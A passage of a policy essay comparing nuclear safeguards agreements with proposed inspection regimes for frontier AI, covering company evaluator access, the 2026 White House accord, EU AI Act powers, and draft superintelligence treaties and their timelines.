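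The criticism is fair, judging by the published terms. But by November outsiders were working on unreleased models, which the September pledges had not required anyone to allow. The weakness is that this access may not last. One of OpenAI's pilots ends after six weeks and another after four months, and the Associated Press notes that both companies can limit the evaluators' access or end it. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but banks cannot dismiss those examiners.

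### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although his company has a testing agreement with the US centre.

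Each company that signed the US AI accord agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check those controls, use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. None of this gives a government access to a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company picks its auditor and the two decide what to examine. The accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

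The accord set no deadlines, but officials and the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by that January date. Four months is short compared with the two years that the NPT allowed its original parties. But a company that misses these deadlines owes an explanation only to the White House, which has not said how it will monitor the accord.

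### A network without the power to sign

The national testing bodies also work together. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as co-ordinator.

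Members have run joint tests to learn whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered more languages and, in July 2025, AI agents, including how they handle sensitive information and cyber tasks. This work is useful preparation for inspections, because a developer could easily dispute results that vary between laboratories. It did not test whether members could share access to a closed model, since anyone could already download Llama.

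The Network could not be a party to a safeguards-style agreement. Its members founded it with a joint mission statement rather than a treaty, and gave it no legal personality, inspectorate or power to enter into agreements, so the members must sign any agreements themselves. For example, Britain and Australia already belonged to the Network when their governments signed a separate memorandum for their institutes to share information on AI risks and testing (Australian Government, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety*, 2026).

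The IAEA was already a working organisation when the NPT gave it responsibility for safeguards. Governments that wanted the Network to have a similar role under an AI treaty would first have to turn it into an organisation, as Belfield and others have proposed (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024).

### The European Commission's legal power

The European Commission can get access to AI models without the developer signing an agreement. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, with access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source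 code, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can require changes and ultimately order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can test a model only after consulting a board of the member states. It must also either lack enough information from the company to judge whether the company is complying, or be investigating a systemic risk, perhaps after a warning from its panel of scientists. Each request for access must include the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine.

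The Act also requires something like a state's initial report on its nuclear material. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission depends on companies to report their models, as the IAEA depends on states to declare their uranium, though the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

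The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and the Commission did not have to wait for 27 parliaments to pass their own laws. By contrast, chemical weapons inspectors could not enter American commercial plants until 2000, after Congress had passed a law and the Commerce Department had issued rules. Companies cannot negotiate their duties under the Act. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers an easier way to show that they comply, but the Act still applies to it.

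The power applies only to the European market, so a developer can keep the Commission from examining a model by not offering it in Europe. The Act exempts AI made solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally is debatable. The US centre has tested models that remain unreleased, but only because their developers provided them.

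## Draft AI treaties and the case for and against a second agreement

The European Commission can examine a model only if its developer offers it in Europe. Researchers have drafted treaties that would apply to AI developers everywhere, and others have outlined an agency to inspect them. They disagree about who would do the inspecting and what would give the inspectors their rights.

### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

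Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like current methods. The book's accompanying treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from a new International Superintelligence Agency. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and call their numbers guesses.

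Unlike Article III of the NPT, this draft spells out what the inspectors may do. Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, each state must move its larger AI chip clusters to sites it has declared to the agency. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the same date, the state must send a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and, where available, serial numbers, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. The agency may continuously monitor on site how the chips are used. It can post inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches.

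If the agency cannot be sure that a group of chips is not being used for banned work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. This goes much further than nuclear safeguards, under which a state that the IAEA cannot check is allowed to keep its plants running.

The agency can also order a challenge inspection if it has credible information about a suspected site and a majority of its 15-member council approves. The state must then open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. A state can face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

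Another article lets the agency test models, which would make it an international evaluator. But the article covers models that developers produce through declared training under the treaty, so it seems to leave out any model that a company trained before the treaty began and has not trained further, and those would probably be the most capable models in existence.

The drafters expected a real treaty to leave out many of these details. They kept their numbers to make the text more concrete, and they point out that under the NPT the details of inspection "were decided between each country and the IAEA". That is formally correct, but it suggests that each country bargained for its own terms, when the IAEA used one standard text for every non-nuclear-weapon state and even North Korea obtained only minor amendments. Apart from the Euratom and Japanese protocols and the confidential working rules,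 the NPT left each government to decide little more than when inspections would begin.

Gaps in the draft could bring back the same kind of delay. The draft has no article on how states join or when the treaty enters into force. Because the 120 days run from entry into force, a state that joined three years later would already have missed the deadline. The inspected state must also approve the members of a challenge inspection team. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but a government could hold up an inspection by approving nobody. The CWC's rule, which treats silence as acceptance, would close this gap.

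### The November 2025 version

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 its staff published a reworked text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which kept the thresholds, the 120 days and much of the wording but gave the power to different people.

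| | Book's draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Staff of the new agency | Inspectors sent by the parties, with a technical body co-ordinating them |
| Council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, which may add others |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
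| Urgent change to a threshold | Director-General at once, for 30 days; then a council majority | The same 30 days; then consensus of the council |
| Amendment of the main text | Acceptance by every party | Consensus of the council |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months |

The agreement itself again grants the inspection rights, and states sign nothing further with the technical body. Any training run above 10²² operations, in any country, needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The technical body must share everything it learns with both governments. Scher and colleagues expect each government to trust only its own analysis, which is a reasonable guess because the two spy on each other.

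While the council consists of the United States and China, the consensus rule would let either country veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the book's draft, the other council members could outvote either of them.

The November agreement also lacks articles on joining and on entry into force, though an appendix covers the preparations. States would locate their chips and train staff beforehand, so that inspectors could begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day. Under the appendix's schedule, clusters of about 100 chips would take until day 100, and those near the 16-chip limit until the second year. Article V, however, sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters. The drafters evidently doubted that states could meet that deadline for the smallest ones.

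### An agency before the treaty

Belfield's plan comes closest to the nuclear sequence, in which the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the NPT. An International AI Agency would grow in five phases from the International Network of testing institutes, which currently has no legal power to sign agreements. The members would test models together, set up ways to share results, and agree on common standards at the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. The agency would then check whether companies meet those standards, at first by seeing whether they had published what they promised. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

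Belfield writes that participating states "could allow" the agency access. Each state would therefore have to admit the inspectors itself, unless a later treaty did so for all of them. Belfield proposes a later treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI. It would bar exports of the most advanced chips to states that do not comply with the agency's standards.

In a 2026 blog post, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 for guidance on inspecting AI. They sorted inspectors by employer: the other parties, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing one. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often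 as bilateral treaties did.

The Uppsala group concludes that a multilateral AI treaty needs a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. The inspectorate would continuously monitor data on power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and anomalies would automatically trigger inspections, because states seldom accuse a violator that has a powerful friend. The evidence for this recommendation is limited. The group did its analysis in a two-day research event, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms it counted did not use institutional inspectors. It also does not report whether the inspectors' rights came from the treaty or from a separate agreement, so its figures cannot show whether an AI treaty needs both.

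### What a second agreement would offer

An agency that existed before the treaty, as Belfield's agency would, has to consent to its new task. Its governing body could give that consent in one decision covering every party, so the need for consent does not explain why each state should sign a separate agreement.

Secrecy is a better reason for a separate agreement. A nuclear inspector may learn how a plant works, but an AI inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. Countries also have different secrets to protect. One may host several leading developers and military computing, while another may have only data centres that it rents to foreigners. A separate agreement with each country could give it the protection it needs.

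Both drafts provide most of this protection without a second agreement. They let the agency or technical body vary its methods according to how sensitive each site is. In the November version, sensitive sites may rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas, and inspectors at a training run may not take away data or storage devices. These rules are specific to each site, much like facility agreements under the CWC, and inspectors need not wait for a national agreement before their first visit.

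States can also change a second agreement without amending the treaty. The NPT has never been amended, but most parties have accepted wider inspections through the Additional Protocol. The book's draft requires every party to accept an amendment, so one government could block an amendment that widened inspectors' access. Optional protocols would let willing states accept wider access anyway.

However, separate agreements have been a slow way to keep technical rules up to date, and dozens of states still have no Additional Protocol in force. In their post, Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months. Under the drafts, the Director-General changes a threshold at once and the council confirms it within 30 days, which suits that pace much better. But governments must accept in advance limits they have not yet seen.

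Taiwan provides the strongest case for a second agreement. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and both drafts depend on tracking new chips from the factory on. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Taiwan could hardly join as a state under an agreement that China helped to lead, so even a treaty with full inspection rights would probably need a separate agreement to let inspectors into TSMC's factories.

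### What it would cost

Most delays in concluding nuclear safeguards agreements did little harm, because a country with no reactor takes years to build one and others can see the construction. AI chips can be shipped by air, so a party that had not yet concluded its inspection agreement could fill an existing data centre with imported chips in weeks. Foreign companies could then rent the chips remotely.

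Both drafts presume approval for chip sales between parties and refusal for sales to outsiders. If drafters simply added a second agreement for inspections, a government could join the treaty, buy chips as a party in good standing and leave the inspection agreement unsigned. The NPT's supply rule avoids this problem by tying exports to safeguards on the material, whatever the buyer's treaty status.

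A second agreement also gives a reluctant government a second chance to bargain, as the safeguards agreement gave North Korea. A country with a major chip factory or a large share of the world's data centres would have more to bargain with. Scher and colleagues expect that states with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement serves their interests. Those states would bargain before joining in any case, and a separate inspection agreement would let them bargain again once the other members were relying on their membership.

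Separate terms would also create suspicion, which the common text of nuclear safeguards agreements avoided. If the United States settled its terms privately with an evaluator, the Chinese government would assume they were lighter than its own, and the American government would assume the same about China's terms. Publishing every agreement would help, but the IAEA's experience suggests that the important details would move into confidential working rules.

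### Treaties that must bind the strongest states

Experience with nuclear safeguards comes almost entirely from states without nuclear weapons, because the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT made only voluntary offers to accept safeguards. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would require inspections in nearly every country except the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place.

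No stronger government could press these two to sign an inspection agreement the way the United States pressed North Korea. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) uses Iran and Syria to show how much enforcement depends on major powers. The United States substantially weakened the Iran nuclear deal by leaving it and restoring sanctions. After the OPCW found that Syria had violated the CWC, Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. Wasil concludes that agreements need continuing support from national governments, which no institution can replace.

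This weakens the case both for and against a second agreement. The American voluntary offer was slow to enter into force, but American chemical plants also opened to inspectors years late under the CWC, which already contained the inspectors' rights. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American law that implemented the CWC as a precedent for making private industry comply. An AI treaty would also need such a law, since private companies own most of the data centres, and Congress could delay or dilute it, as it did with the CWC.

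Mutual inspection creates a pressure that both nuclear systems lack. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the lorries leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty and its inspection protocol gave both sides these rights. If one government had barred the other's inspectors, the other could have done the same at once. The November agreement uses this arrangement for the United States and China, for whom it is a better precedent than the NPT. Mutual inspection would not work for a country that has no inspectors to send or no interest in sending them, so most of the other parties would still need a common agency.

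### The timetable in AI time

If an AI treaty copied the deadlines in Article III.4 and entered into force on 1 January 2028, its original parties would have until 29 June 2028 to open talks with the evaluator. They would have until 29 December 2029, almost two years after the treaty began, to bring their agreements into force. A state that joined later would have eighteen months from joining to do so.

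METR, the evaluator that now works inside Anthropic, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates fall between the two. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

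The growth during a gap in inspection follows from the doubling time:

growth = 2^(length of the gap ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in eighteen months (4.5 doublings). If a model could handle a 16-hour task at the start, its successors could handle a task of about nine working weeks by the end.

| Time without inspection | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
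|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days (both drafts) | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 18 months (a later party under Article III.4) | 7 times | 23 times | about 70 times |
| 24 months (an original party under Article III.4) | 13 times | 64 times | about 290 times |

All these figures are extrapolations, and the spread between the columns shows how much they depend on which past years are projected forward. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, was already "at least 16 hours". METR also corrected its method that month, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks come largely from software work, and a model that succeeds half the time at a nine-week project is not 23 times as dangerous as one that succeeds half the time at a two-day project.

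The treaty might also change the trend, since much of the growth would stop if states obeyed a ban on large training runs, but nobody could confirm that they were obeying it until inspectors arrived. Without relying on the trend, Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days, and 100,000 could do it in under three hours. A state with the smaller cluster could complete more than 400 such runs before an eighteen-month deadline.

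A reactor like North Korea's takes years to build and fuel, so an eighteen-month wait for a safeguards agreement was tolerable if the state then signed one. The same wait would be too long for AI even if every government met its deadline, and delays like those of many NPT parties would make it longer.

### Remedies for delay

The treaty could include a standard inspection agreement as an annex, which would bind each party until it and the evaluator agreed on other terms. Suppose Norland, the imaginary state from earlier examples, joins such a treaty and wants special rules for a data centre that its defence ministry uses. Under the NPT, the IAEA would have no rights in Norland while the two sides negotiated. With a default annex, inspectors would work under the standard terms during the talks, so delay would hurt Norland more than the inspectors. The draft in If Anyone Builds It already has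 a default that favours the state, under which a smaller training run counts as approved if the agency neither answers nor asks for more time within 30 days.

A default annex would have eliminated the delay for most of the small late parties. Guinea-Bissau would have accepted inspection when it joined the NPT, and its officials would not have had to take a second document through constitutional procedures decades later. North Korea would have had to accept inspection in 1985 or stay out of the NPT. Some governments would stay out of an AI treaty for the same reason, and the others would have to judge whether it is better to have such a government as an uninspected party or as an open non-party. Both drafts let only parties buy chips freely, so I expect few governments would stay out for long.

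The annex has to be ready before the treaty opens, which is hard. The committee that wrote the nuclear standard took nine months and could build on more than a decade of IAEA practice. Methods for checking how AI chips are being used are much less mature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that fully robust monitoring mechanisms on the chips would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones would be possible in months. An early annex would have to rely on people and cameras. It would also need a workforce on the first day, and the Uppsala group notes that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies.

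Provisional application is the quickest remedy. A government applies an agreement from signature while its parliament considers ratification, as Greece did with its safeguards agreement. Iran applied the Additional Protocol in the same way, and twice stopped without having to leave any treaty. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring every party to apply the inspection agreement provisionally until ratification, and by making withdrawal from the whole treaty the only way to stop. Both drafts require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the state must give up its larger chip clusters or disable them under supervision. But a government could not promise provisional application if its constitution forbids foreign inspections without a vote in parliament, and the United States would probably argue about whether its own constitution does so.

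The treaty could instead require each state to settle its inspection agreement before it ratifies, as the Euratom countries and Japan chose to do with the NPT. No state would then have the standing of a party while it was still negotiating inspections. But the delay would come before membership, when the state has promised nothing. The five Euratom countries ratified the NPT almost seven years after it opened for signature. A similar delay would be a poor outcome for AI unless the leading states negotiated their inspection agreements at the same time as the treaty.

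For the United States and China this order is probably unavoidable, because neither would ratify without knowing exactly what foreign inspectors could see. Scher and colleagues propose that the two governments test the methods for verifying chip use on each other before the full agreement takes effect. This makes the draft's missing article on entry into force important. If the treaty could take effect without one of the two countries, the other would be accepting limits alone. If it required ratification by a long list of states, any of them could hold it up. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. Requiring ratification only by the United States, China and a few states that control the chip supply would carry less risk.

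Withholding benefits works on governments that want something from abroad, as North Korea did until its purchase of Soviet reactors fell through. Chips would be a stronger inducement than reactors. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. The benefit should depend on having an inspection agreement in force, because rewarding membership alone would repeat the flaw in the drafts' presumption of approval. The book's draft improves on the NPT's unverified supply rule by having the agency track each sale, with 14 days' notice and a chance to observe the transfer.

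Chips that a country already owns would keep working for a few years after a cut-off. A cut-off is also weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because American companies design most AI chips and China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.
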